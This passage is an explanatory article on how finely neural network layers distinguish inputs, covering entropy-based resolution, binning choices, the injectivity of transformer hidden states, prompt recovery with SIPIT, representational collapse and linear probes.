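# Measuring how finely neural network layers distinguish inputs

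## What it means for a layer to tell two inputs apart

A neural network computes an output from an input, such as an image or a passage of text, in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines a list of numbers using weights learned in training, usually applies a nonlinear function (the activation function) to the results, and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its hidden state for that input. For two different photographs, each layer produces two hidden states, which may be far apart, close together, or identical.

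The resolution of a layer is how finely it separates a given set of inputs. Researchers who study the inside of networks care about resolution because later layers have only the layer's hidden state to work from. If that state is the same for two inputs, no later layer can separate them. But two hidden states can also differ without the difference having any effect. So "this layer distinguishes these inputs" can mean only that some number in the hidden states differs, or it can mean, more strongly, that the numbers differ by enough to matter for some purpose. Most disagreements about measuring resolution are about how large a difference is enough.

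A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, then computes one hidden state per token position in every layer. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026), has 64 layers, so a ten-token sentence yields 640 hidden states, each with thousands of components. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. The hidden state after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the additions from twenty layers, and a difference that enters the stream early stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

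Whether a transformer layer tells two texts apart can depend on which position is examined. The hidden state at a position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to reconstruct texts from their hidden states. The sentences "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed" have identical hidden states at "bank" in all 64 layers, because the texts have not diverged yet, but their states can differ at the last word. For a transformer, the asymmetry above therefore applies to the states at all positions taken together, since later layers can draw on any earlier position. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), which covers 25 models, averages the hidden states over tokens whenever the stretch of text under study is longer than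 one token. This is sensible, but it loses some differences, because two different sets of states can have the same average.

### Counting the inputs that share a state

The most direct definition of resolution comes from Song, Marsili and Jo (2018), in *Resolution and Relevance Trade-offs in Deep Learning*. Run M inputs through the network, note the hidden state that a layer produces for each, and put inputs with the same state into the same group. If kₛ is the number of inputs in the group with state s, the resolution of the layer is the entropy of the group sizes:

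H[s] = −Σₛ (kₛ/M) log₂(kₛ/M)

H[s] is the average number of bits needed to identify the group an input falls in. It is 0 when all M inputs share one state and reaches its maximum, log₂ M, when every input has its own state. If eight inputs fall into four pairs, with a different state for each pair, H[s] is 2 bits out of a possible 3.

H[s] depends only on the sizes of the groups, so a layer that groups all the handwritten threes together can get the same H[s] as one that groups the same number of random images. It measures how much a layer separates inputs but doesn't measure whether that separation is good.

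Song and colleagues applied the definition to a deep belief network, an older kind of network whose hidden units are randomly set to 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the layer before. It is trained one layer at a time, without labels. Their network had ten hidden layers, narrowing from 500 units to 5, and they trained it on the 60,000 images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To get one definite state per image, they set each unit to 1 if its probability of being 1 was above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise. This changed little, because most of the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1 after training. Each hidden state is therefore a string of binary digits, and two images can have exactly the same one.

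Resolution fell at every layer. Some of that fall was unavoidable, because the last layer's five binary units have only 32 possible states and can carry at most 5 bits, while keeping 60,000 images distinct takes 15.9 bits. But twenty units have about a million possible states, enough for every image, so the merging up to the seventh layer came from the weights rather than a shortage of states. The controls also suggest that the weights matter. Most layers kept nearly all images distinct or merged nearly all of them before training, and also after Song and colleagues trained the network on images with shuffled pixels. The layers spread evenly between these extremes only in the network trained on real digits.

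One might expect a layer with higher resolution to be a better layer. Song and colleagues argue otherwise, and to make the case they introduce a companion quantity, relevance:

H[k] = −Σₖ (k·mₖ/M) log₂(k·mₖ/M)

Here mₖ is the number of groups that contain exactly k inputs, so k·mₖ/M is the share of inputs in groups of size k. Relevance is high when the groups come in many different sizes. The reasoning is that, without labels, only group size can distinguish one kind of group from another. A large group suggests that the layer has captured a common feature, while size does not distinguish among a thousand groups of one image each. Relevance is therefore zero when every input is in its own group or all inputs share one group, and it can be high only between these extremes.

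In the trained network, relevance rose up to the eighth layer and then fell, while the sum of resolution and relevance peaked at the sixth. Losing one bit of resolution added more than one bit of relevance in the shallower layers, about one bit at the sixth, and less than one bit in the deeper layers. Song and colleagues then had the network generate digits starting from each layer in turn. The second layer produced varied digits, some of them odd-looking, and the tenth produced stereotyped ones. The sixth came closest to the training data, as measured by using a separate classifier to label the generated images and comparing the proportions of the ten digits with those in the training set. A network could score well on this measure while drawing ugly digits. The best layer was again the one where a bit of resolution lost added about a bit of relevance when they used images of lowercase letters,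 and when they used other deep networks that narrowed gradually. At least in networks of this kind, the layer that separated the most inputs was not the most useful one by this measure.

### When no two states coincide

The definition requires that different inputs can produce the same hidden state, which hardly ever happens in most networks. Modern networks have continuous activations, so a unit might output 0.4173 for one image and 0.4174 for another. When Song and colleagues extended their tests to ordinary image classifiers, whose hidden states are real numbers, they had to convert every value to 0 or 1 before they had anything to count.

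Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, explain that if a network has random starting weights, an invertible activation function (one that never sends two values to the same output) and infinitely precise arithmetic, any two different inputs give different activations with probability one. Every group then has a single member, and H[s] equals log₂ M in every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers. A theorem in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) implies that, for a finite set of inputs and common smooth activation functions, the information that a layer carries about its input is a constant that does not depend on the network's weights. This quantity is the same for a randomly initialised network and a fully trained one, and for the first layer and the last, so it cannot be used to compare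 them.

Rounding in computer hardware mostly doesn't fix the problem with this definition, because it merges few states. A standard 32-bit number can take about four billion values, and Lorenzen and colleagues saw almost no loss between layers at that precision. Even at 8 bits, or 256 values per unit, networks of ordinary width trained on MNIST kept nearly everything distinct until the final layer. They saw much merging only when they forced the images through a layer of two units, which lowered accuracy from over 95% to around 90%. The one real exception is the widely used activation function ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so two inputs that differ only in the negative values can end up with the same state. Because of such cases, nearly every input has its own state, but not all do.

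The usual fix is to divide the range of each activation into bins, treat all values in a bin as equal, and compute the entropy of the rounded states. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) used this approach, known as binned mutual information, with 30 bins per unit. The states can then coincide again, so H[s] changes, but the changes are due partly to the layer and partly to the bins.

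### Eight inputs on a line

A layer with a single unit is enough to show how much the bins contribute. Suppose that eight inputs produce the states 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.50, 0.51, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92. All eight are different, so the exact definition gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now cut the line into bins, starting from zero:

| Bin width | Group sizes | Resolution H[s] | Relevance H[k] |
|---|---|---|---|
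| 0.005 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 3, 2, 3 | 1.56 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1 | 8 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The middle value comes from two groups of three inputs and one group of two: 2 × (3/8) × log₂(8/3) + (2/8) × log₂ 4 = 1.06 + 0.50 = 1.56. An investigator can report that this layer separates all of the inputs or none of them by changing only the bin width, since the layer and the inputs are the same in every row.

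Real data show the same pattern. In *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, Marsili and Roudi (2022) sort recordings of a neuron's electrical spikes into time bins. When the bins are so short that none holds two spikes, resolution is at its maximum and relevance is zero. As the bins widen, resolution falls steadily to zero, while relevance rises to a peak and then falls. Marsili and Roudi acknowledge that resolution is not an absolute measure, because it depends on how one defines the variables, and they treat it as a quantity to vary. They score a neuron by the area under the curve of relevance against resolution, taken over all bin widths, so they don't have to choose a single correct width.

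Resolution also depends on where the bin edges are. If the width stays at 0.1 but the bins shift by 0.005, the edges fall at 0.005, 0.105 and so on. These edges split each of the three clusters, so the groups contain 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 2 inputs, and resolution rises from 1.56 bits to 2.5.

### Tolerance, inputs and reader

Anyone who measures resolution has to settle a tolerance, a set of inputs and a reader, whether or not they say so.

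The tolerance is the size of difference below which two hidden states count as the same. In the example it was the bin width. There is no natural value to shrink it towards. *Maximal Relevance and Optimal Learning Machines* (2019) uses the standard result that the entropy of a continuous quantity, measured at a small precision Δ, grows as −log Δ, so each halving of the bin width adds about one bit as long as there are enough inputs to fill the bins. A tolerance also has units, and a network's units are arbitrary. If we multiply all eight states by ten and divide the next layer's incoming weights by ten, the network computes the same function, but bins of width 0.1 now give 3 bits instead of 1.56. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore means little unless we know the scale of the states or what the next layer does with them.

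The result also depends on which inputs are tested. With bins of width 0.1, the layer separates all three inputs if an investigator tests only those at 0.00, 0.50 and 0.90, but none if the investigator tests only those at 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02. An investigator can easily choose widely spaced inputs by accident, for example by testing a language model on sentences about unrelated topics, and wrongly conclude that it separates sentences well. The number of inputs, M, matters too, since H[s] can never exceed log₂ M. A layer that reaches this maximum on 1,000 inputs might not reach the higher maximum for a million.

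The reader is whatever uses the hidden state, such as the next layer, a small model that an investigator trains, a distance formula, or a program that checks two lists of numbers for equality. In the example, the equality check separates all eight inputs, while a next layer that computes max(0, x − 0.7) returns zero for the first five and keeps only the last three distinct. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) states the general point: "A hidden layer is only meaningful relative to what reads it." The paper compared the last hidden layer of several language models with the scores that the models compute from it for each possible next token. Computing the scores stretches some directions and shrinks others, and differences due to part of speech made up a larger share of the structure in the scores than in the hidden layer. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations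 in ambiguous word pairs* reports a much wider gap between readers in Llama-3.2-3B. Switching off a single layer collapsed the fine differences between the model's predictions but left the hidden states for different contexts broadly separate, so measuring distances between the states would have shown little damage.

The choice of reader and tolerance can also make a layer's resolution look coarse where exact matching makes it look perfect. *Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) defines what a hidden state represents as whatever a chosen procedure can recover from it. The procedure used in the paper searches for an input whose hidden state matches the given one as closely as possible. In VGG19, an image-recognition network, the researchers added noise to the states of lower and middle layers until the noisy states' correlation with the originals fell to about 0.3, and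 the search still recovered the image closely. These noisy states all differ under exact matching, but they represent the same image when this search is the reader. Onoo and colleagues also had to choose a tolerance for this reader, and they counted a text as recovered if fewer than 30% of its tokens were wrong. That is loose for some purposes, because three wrong words in an eleven-word sentence can reverse its meaning.

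Researchers have made these choices in roughly four ways, each with its own view of what counts as distinguishing two inputs. Under exact distinctness, any difference counts. The tolerance is zero or just above rounding error, the claim covers every possible input, and the only reader is a test for equality. Under the decoding view, a difference counts when a probe, a small model trained on the hidden states, can use it to predict some property of the input. The probe is the reader, and its error rate serves as the tolerance. The geometric view uses the distances between hidden states and the number of directions in which they vary, so the reader is the investigator's formula for distance. The threshold view, which comes from the study of perception, measures how far an input must move before the change in the response stands out from noise, so the noise sets the tolerance. In neuroscience,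 the last three views are closely related. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that the geometry of a population of neurons determines both what a linear decoder can extract and the Fisher information, a measure of how well a noisy response reveals a small change in the stimulus. The Fisher information in turn limits how small a difference an observer can detect. Neurons are naturally noisy, but most artificial networks give the same hidden state every time for the same input, so an investigator who wants a threshold has to add noise and choose how much.

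## The view that different prompts always keep different hidden states

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Nikolaou and colleagues argue that in practice different prompts never end up with the same hidden state. Theirs is the best case for treating exact distinctness as a basic fact about language models. The claim is surprising because several parts of a transformer discard differences. Normalisation removes each vector's average and scale. Activation functions such as SiLU give the same output for some pairs of different numbers. Attention, the step that lets a token position draw on earlier positions, averages many vectors into one.

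Their argument relies on the fact that a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many prompts. A function that gives many numbers the same output can still keep a finite set of numbers apart. For example, suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and computes (x − θ)² from an input x. Infinitely many pairs of numbers share an output, because θ + a and θ − a always give the same result. But if the only possible inputs are 1 and 3, their outputs are equal only when θ is exactly 2, and a θ drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being 2.

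### The theorem and its proof

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual kind in language models. It assumes the following:

- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, meaning that around any point it equals a convergent power series, as polynomials and exponentials do.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, so that no single value has positive probability.
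- Training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one, for any two prompts s and s′,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

where θ_T stands for the weights after T training steps and r(s; θ_T) is the final-layer hidden state at the last token of s. Nikolaou and colleagues focus on the last token because the model computes its next-token prediction from that state alone. The requirement of analyticity excludes ReLU, which has a corner at zero, but they checked 18 well-known models and found that all of them use analytic activation functions.

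The proof first shows that the whole transformer is an analytic function of its weights, because sums, products, quotients and compositions of analytic functions are analytic. An analytic function that equals zero throughout a region with some volume must equal zero everywhere. For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is also an analytic function of the weights. It is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve on a plane. In the one-weight example, that set is the single point θ = 2.

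The next step is to show that the distance between the two prompts' hidden states is not zero for every setting of the weights, which takes only one setting that separates them. If the prompts differ in their last token or in their length, one can switch off everything except the last token's starting vector and its position, and choose values that differ between the two prompts. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copies in the token from there. The two prompts therefore collide only for weights in a set of measure zero, which random initialisation avoids with probability one. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, it also avoids the collision sets of all pairs at once with probability one.

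Finally, Nikolaou and colleagues show that training doesn't undo this. A gradient step could create collisions with positive probability only by flattening a region of weight space with positive volume onto a collision set. They examine the step's Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the step locally expands or shrinks volume. This determinant is analytic and nonzero somewhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step can stretch or bend a region but can't flatten it. The same holds for any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches.

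The one-weight example shows why the step size matters. If training minimises (θ − 2)²/2, it moves θ towards the collision at 2. A single step of size 1 moves every starting value to exactly 2. A step of size 0.5 only halves the remaining distance, so a θ that starts elsewhere never reaches 2. But after 20 such steps, θ is about a million times closer to 2 than when it started, and the outputs for 1 and 3, which differ by 4|θ − 2|, are about a million times closer together. These outputs remain distinct, as the theorem guarantees, but the theorem sets no lower bound on the gap between them, so how far apart a real model keeps its prompts has to be measured.

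### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a set of Python code. For each model, they compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no collisions in any layer. They plot the distances against a threshold of 10⁻⁶. In the test itself, they counted two states as equal only if every component matched to about one part in 100,000. The smallest distances they found were:

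| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Every entry is at least a thousand times the threshold. Distances also grow with depth, which Nikolaou and colleagues interpret as deeper layers sharpening the distinctions between prompts. A follow-up study, *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025), suggests instead that margins grow because the vectors themselves get longer. When von Strauss divided the margins in Llama-3 and Qwen models by the typical vector length in each layer, they stayed roughly level.

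A random sample could miss collisions between prompts that are unusually alike, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran an exhaustive test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the resulting states, again finding no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model. That is ten times the 34 billion pairs that Gemma's vocabulary allows for one prompt, so they seem to have compared only continuations of the same prompt. For GPT-2, with its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the same method would give about 13 billion pairs.

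They also tried to produce collisions with prompts that lead to the same answer. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next token was always "dog", yet the two closest final states were still 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 apart in Llama. This is good evidence that the final state keeps traces of text that does not affect the predicted token. It also shows that exact distinctness is an easy standard to meet.

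The closest pairs in the main search were near-duplicates, typically a code snippet and the same snippet with one or more newlines added at the end. In the examples Nikolaou and colleagues print, these pairs are 1.274 apart in Llama and 1.146 apart in Mistral.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

If every prompt has its own hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the hidden states at every position in one layer and the ability to run the model.

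SIPIT works from left to right, since each state depends only on the tokens up to its position. At the first position, it feeds the model one candidate token after another until the resulting state matches the observed one, and keeps that token. It then does the same at each later position, keeping the tokens it has already found, so each position takes at most one pass through the vocabulary. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary, this takes at most about a million tests, while trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10⁹⁴.

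SIPIT uses a gradient to shorten the search. It puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token, moves that vector in the direction that brings the resulting state closer to the observed one, and then tries the tokens whose vectors are nearest. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked, but took over an hour per prompt. An earlier gradient method for finding prompts, which Nikolaou and colleagues adapted to this task, recovered none. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered every 10-token prompt after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Strings of random tokens were quicker to recover than ordinary sentences. Nikolaou and colleagues suspect that the states of ordinary sentences are closer together, which makes the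 gradient less useful.

A second theorem covers states that contain errors, such as the rounding noise of deployed hardware. For a given prefix, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate next tokens produce. If the error at each position is smaller than Δ/2, SIPIT still recovers the exact prompt, because each state remains closer to its error-free value than to the state any other candidate token would produce.

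So the margin is what matters in practice, and Nikolaou and colleagues give some idea of its size. They tried 1,000 possible next tokens after each of 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small. Averaged over the prompts, the smallest distance between the resulting states was 1.85 in the first layer and 4.64 in the last, which would leave room for errors of about 0.9 and 2.3. These figures somewhat overstate the margin, because the full vocabulary is fifty times larger than the set they tried and some prompts fall below the average.

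SIPIT's success is weaker evidence for the main theorem than it may seem. The theorem is about the last state alone, while SIPIT uses one state per token, and each state only has to identify one token given all the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that recovering a prompt from its final state is possible only in principle so far, and leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of gradient-based inversion, also starts from the states at all positions. It takes the theorem as settled for GPT-2 and treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. *Rep2Text* (2025) studies the harder question of how much of a text one can recover from the last state alone.

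A unique answer can exist without anyone being able to find it. A cryptographic hash function, for example, gives practically every document its own code, but it is designed to keep anyone from recovering the document from that code.

### Weights, activations and rounding

Real models don't quite meet the theorem's assumptions. Von Strauss extends the proof to the last-token state in every layer and to the Adam optimiser, which developers commonly use instead of plain gradient descent. But he notes that the guarantee may fail if training clips the gradients or updates the weights in low precision, and both are common in training large models. Also, a computer can store only finitely many different weight values, and a finite set has measure zero. So a result that holds for all weights outside some set of measure zero does not, strictly speaking, apply to any model on a computer. The theorem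 makes widespread collisions in a real model implausible, but the evidence against rarer ones has to come from the searches.

The theorem does not rule out the margin shrinking towards zero during training, as it does in the one-weight example. But when von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the margins showed no steady drift after adjusting for vector length.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested rounding by storing the models' weights with 8 or 4 bits each, and found no collisions. Their claim that this kind of rounding "more than doubles the minimum distance between representations" holds for all three models with 8-bit weights, but only for Phi-4-mini with 4-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, the smallest final-layer distance rises from 8.780 to 18.368 in Phi-4-mini, from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama-3.1-8B (a factor of about 1.8), and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral-7B (about 1.5).

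The full-precision starting points are also uncertain. For Llama's final layer, the minimum is 0.620 in the general search and 1.274 in the rounding test. For Mistral, the figures are 1.274 and 1.136, respectively. These differences might come from using different samples, since a minimum depends on which prompts are included. Swapping the starting points still doesn't support the claim, because Llama's factor rises to 3.7 but Mistral's falls to 1.4. In any case, the larger distances may only mean that rounding the weights made the vectors longer.

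The bigger issue is that rounding the weights is the wrong test for merging. It produces a slightly different network whose hidden states can still take almost any value. Merging happens when one rounds the hidden states themselves, which is what von Strauss did. With 8-bit activations, he found no collisions among his prompts, much as Lorenzen and colleagues found for image classifiers. With 4-bit activations, a modest number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Four bits allow only 16 values per component, so it is fairly impressive that most prompts stayed distinct. But lowering the precision was enough to make the hidden states usually different rather than always different.

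### Prompts that converge as they get longer

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) had already proved a result that seems to contradict the injectivity theorem. It compares a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence after its last token is repeated. The proof assumes that the vectors stay bounded and that the effect of the positional encoding, the signal that indicates how far apart two tokens are, fades to zero with distance. Under these assumptions, the final-layer states at the ends of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as n grows. The paper calls this representational collapse.

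The two hidden states end up nearly equal because attention is an average. The attention weights at each position add up to one, so in a long sequence each token gets a small share, and one more token barely changes the average. The residual stream doesn't separate the states either, because both sequences end in the same token and so both last positions start from the same vector. The two states leave the first layer nearly equal, and each later layer averages again, so they stay nearly equal up to the top layer.

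Suppose that an attention head gives every token equal weight and that the sequence is one 0 followed by n − 1 ones. The average is (n − 1)/n. Adding another 1 changes it to n/(n + 1), a difference of 1/(n(n + 1)), which shrinks quickly as n grows. At n = 50, the averages are 0.98000 and 0.98039. The exact averages differ at any length, but bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can store only multiples of 1/256 between 0.5 and 1, so both of these round to 251/256. A 32-bit format would keep such pairs distinct until the sequence passed about 4,000 tokens.

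Barbero and colleagues observed the same pattern in Google's language model Gemma 7B. They asked it to count the ones in a sequence of ones and compared its final-layer states for sequences that differed by one extra digit. By about 50 digits, the difference between the states was close to the limit of the machine's precision. With random digits, the difference shrank more slowly but kept shrinking. When they inserted a comma after every third digit in a copying task, the states stayed well apart.

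They also found failures in behaviour. Gemini 1.5, when asked for the last digit of a long run of ones that ended in a zero, began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. The theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because runs ending in zero and runs ending in one have different last tokens. Telling Gemini that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped a good deal, so the failure depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the run's length.

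Length alone doesn't cause collapse. Barbero and colleagues give the example of an attention head whose scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 for one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 for another. As the sequences get longer, the total difference between the two sets of attention weights settles at about 0.92, out of a possible 2. The collapse theorem applies only when the two sequences agree almost everywhere and the positional signal fades.

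The two theorems are compatible because Nikolaou and colleagues fix a maximum prompt length, while Barbero and colleagues let the length grow. Among the finitely many prompts up to a fixed length, the smallest distance between hidden states is greater than zero. In the family of sequences that Barbero and colleagues study, the distance falls towards zero as the length grows but never reaches it. Raising the maximum length can therefore make the smallest distance arbitrarily small, and the injectivity theorem still holds.

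The experiments differ mainly in their prompts. Wikipedia articles and ordinary code rarely contain the same token fifty times in a row. In samples of such text, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance in GPT-2 rises over the first few tokens and then levels off. They conclude that collisions are unlikely at any length. This is a fair conclusion for similar text, but not for the sequences that Barbero and colleagues constructed. Even the natural sample contains a mild version of the problem, because its closest pairs were snippets that differed only in trailing newlines. If the shorter snippet already ends in a newline, adding another produces the kind of pair described in the collapse theorem.

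von Strauss did find shrinkage with length on sampled prompts, but in another quantity. He divided the distance between two states by the number of token positions at which the prompts differ, and for the hardest pairs this ratio fell as the prompts got longer. Some of that fall may be built into the ratio, since longer prompts can differ in more places.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the cause is not missing information. This is true in exact arithmetic. But if rounding to 16 bits erases a difference between hidden states, a probe that receives the rounded states lacks that information.

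### Counting the available states

With finite precision, one can also ask how many different things a transformer could possibly tell apart. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, assume that every vector lies within a distance r of zero and that the model treats two inputs as identical if they fall in the same small cube of side ε. They then prove that a prompt of m vectors with d components each can lead to at most

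(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different output sequences, if the model always picks the most likely next token. The proof is a count. The expression bounds how many inputs one can place in the available space while keeping them more than ε apart, and each distinguishable input leads to only one output.

Suppose 2r/ε is 9, each vector has two components, and the prompt is one vector long. The bound is then 10² = 100 outputs. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are 100 sequences of two tokens, so the model might be able to produce all of them. There are 1,000 sequences of three tokens, so it can produce at most a tenth of them, and this maximum share falls by a factor of ten with each further token. In general, the maximum length at which a model could produce every sequence grows in proportion to the length of the prompt.

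Meyer and colleagues tested this by freezing a model and optimising between one and five input vectors, which didn't have to correspond to real tokens, until the model generated a chosen text. Success stayed high up to a certain text length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The simplest version of the bound predicted lengths about 8 to 20 times those measured, and the most refined version reduced this to 5 to 11 times. The bound therefore predicts the proportional growth correctly, but it is loose. For two of the seven models, it is slightly looser than the factor of less than 10 reported in the abstract.

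The bound concerns outputs, but the same kind of counting applies to collisions between hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state at one position has 4,096 components, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes roughly 17 bits to specify. Prompts of about 3,900 tokens therefore outnumber the possible last-token states, so some prompts of this length must share a last-token state exactly, whatever the weights are. Llama accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Storing the states with 32 bits per component only raises this length to about 7,700 tokens.

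The counting argument does not imply such collisions when the hidden states at every position are available, as they are for SIPIT. Each new token adds 17 bits of text and 65,536 bits of hidden state, so there are always far more possible states than prompts. The argument also does not show that any two texts a person might write would share a last-token state. Almost all possible prompts of 3,900 tokens are strings of random tokens, and a search through 100,000 samples of ordinary text would have practically no chance of finding a pair that collides.

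## The view that a difference counts when a probe can read it

The later layers of a network take weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state and apply simple functions to the results, so they can use a difference between two states only if operations like these can detect it. If a layer's states were like hash codes, the layers above could do almost nothing with them, however distinct they were. The decoding view therefore defines a layer's resolution as what a simple probe can extract from it.

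The usual probe is linear and takes weighted sums of the state's components, much as a transformer layer does in its first step. But the remaining layers together can compute much more than a weighted sum, and they can use information from other token positions. An investigator also trains the probe to find one chosen property, which the model may not use, so it takes a separate experiment to show that the model uses a difference the probe can read.

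Still, an investigator has to limit the probe somehow. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information about the input. Different prompts almost always have different hidden states at every layer, so an unlimited probe could in principle read any property of the prompt from any layer, and all layers would again have the same resolution.

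### Training a linear probe

Hewitt and Liang's own experiment is typical. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, a design that transformers have since displaced. They ran it over about 40,000 sentences from a standard collection with grammatical labels. For each word, they stored the hidden state h, a list of 1,024 numbers, along with the word's part of speech, which was one of 45 tags. The probe computes

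softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights for each tag, b has one constant for each tag, and softmax turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct tags more probable, and leaves the language model alone. On sentences outside the training set, the probe chose the right tag for 97.2% of words.

The separate test sentences are essential because, with 1,024 numbers per state, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on about a thousand training examples. They show whether the fit carries over to new text. Even a successful probe reads little of the state, since its 45 weighted sums cover at most 45 of the 1,024 directions. If two states differ only in directions at right angles to those 45, the probe gives the same reading for both, however far apart they are.

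Researchers had trained probes like this since the mid-2010s. By 2019 they had used them to read tense, sentence length, word order and parts of syntax trees from the hidden states of translation systems and early language models, often with high accuracy. Many took this as evidence that the networks had learned grammar. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes for the layers of image networks in 2016 and compared them to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compared them instead to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their materials.

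### From a score to a resolution

Accuracy on parts of speech shows whether a layer separates 45 categories, but measuring how finely it separates inputs requires a probe that reads a graded variable. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several such variables that linear probes have read from Llama 2, including the latitude of places and the release dates of books.

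The most direct method is to train the probe to estimate the variable, give it pairs of inputs that differ by a known amount, and count how often it orders them correctly. The resolution is the smallest difference at which the probe succeeds at some fixed rate, such as 75%.

One can also measure how far the probe's estimates typically fall from the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then σ determines the smallest gap the probe can read at a given success rate. The investigator chooses that rate as the tolerance. The probe orders 75% of pairs correctly at a gap of about 0.95σ, and 90% at about 1.8σ. So if a probe dates books with a σ of 10 years, it orders 75% of pairs correctly when the books are about 10 years apart, and 90% when they are about 18 years apart. If the probe tends to make the same error on similar books, it will order them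 better than σ implies, which is a reason to test pairs directly.

Sometimes the only available figure is the share of exactly correct answers. Fano's inequality turns it into a minimum amount of information. For K equally likely values and an error rate e, the reading carries at least

I ≥ log₂ K − h(e) − e · log₂(K − 1)

bits, where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Identifying the value from scratch takes log₂ K bits. Someone who already has the probe's answer still needs at most h(e) bits to learn whether it is right and, when it is wrong, at most log₂(K − 1) bits to learn the true value.

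Suppose that a probe reads 64 equally likely values with 50% accuracy. Then h(e) is 1 bit and log₂ 63 is 5.98 bits, so the reading carries at least 6 − 1 − 2.99 = 2.01 bits. Two bits are enough to tell four levels apart, so this probe gets at least as much information as one that reads four levels perfectly. It may get a lot more, depending on its mistakes:

| How the probe reads the 64 values | Accuracy | Information | Equivalent number of levels |
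|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time, otherwise any other value | 50% | 2.01 bits | 4 |
| Right half the time, otherwise one step too high | 50% | about 5 bits | 32 |
| Always finds the right block of 16, then guesses within it | 6% | 2 bits | 4 |

Fano's inequality gives the figure for the worst case, which is the first row. An investigator who keeps the probe's full confusion table can calculate the actual figure. Either figure describes only the probe's reading, not everything in the hidden state. The state carries all 6 bits if no two of the 64 values ever lead to the same state.

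### Why a failed probe sets no upper limit

An equation in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows what a poor score leaves open. Let T be the property, R the hidden state, and the loss the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer. Then

loss = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL

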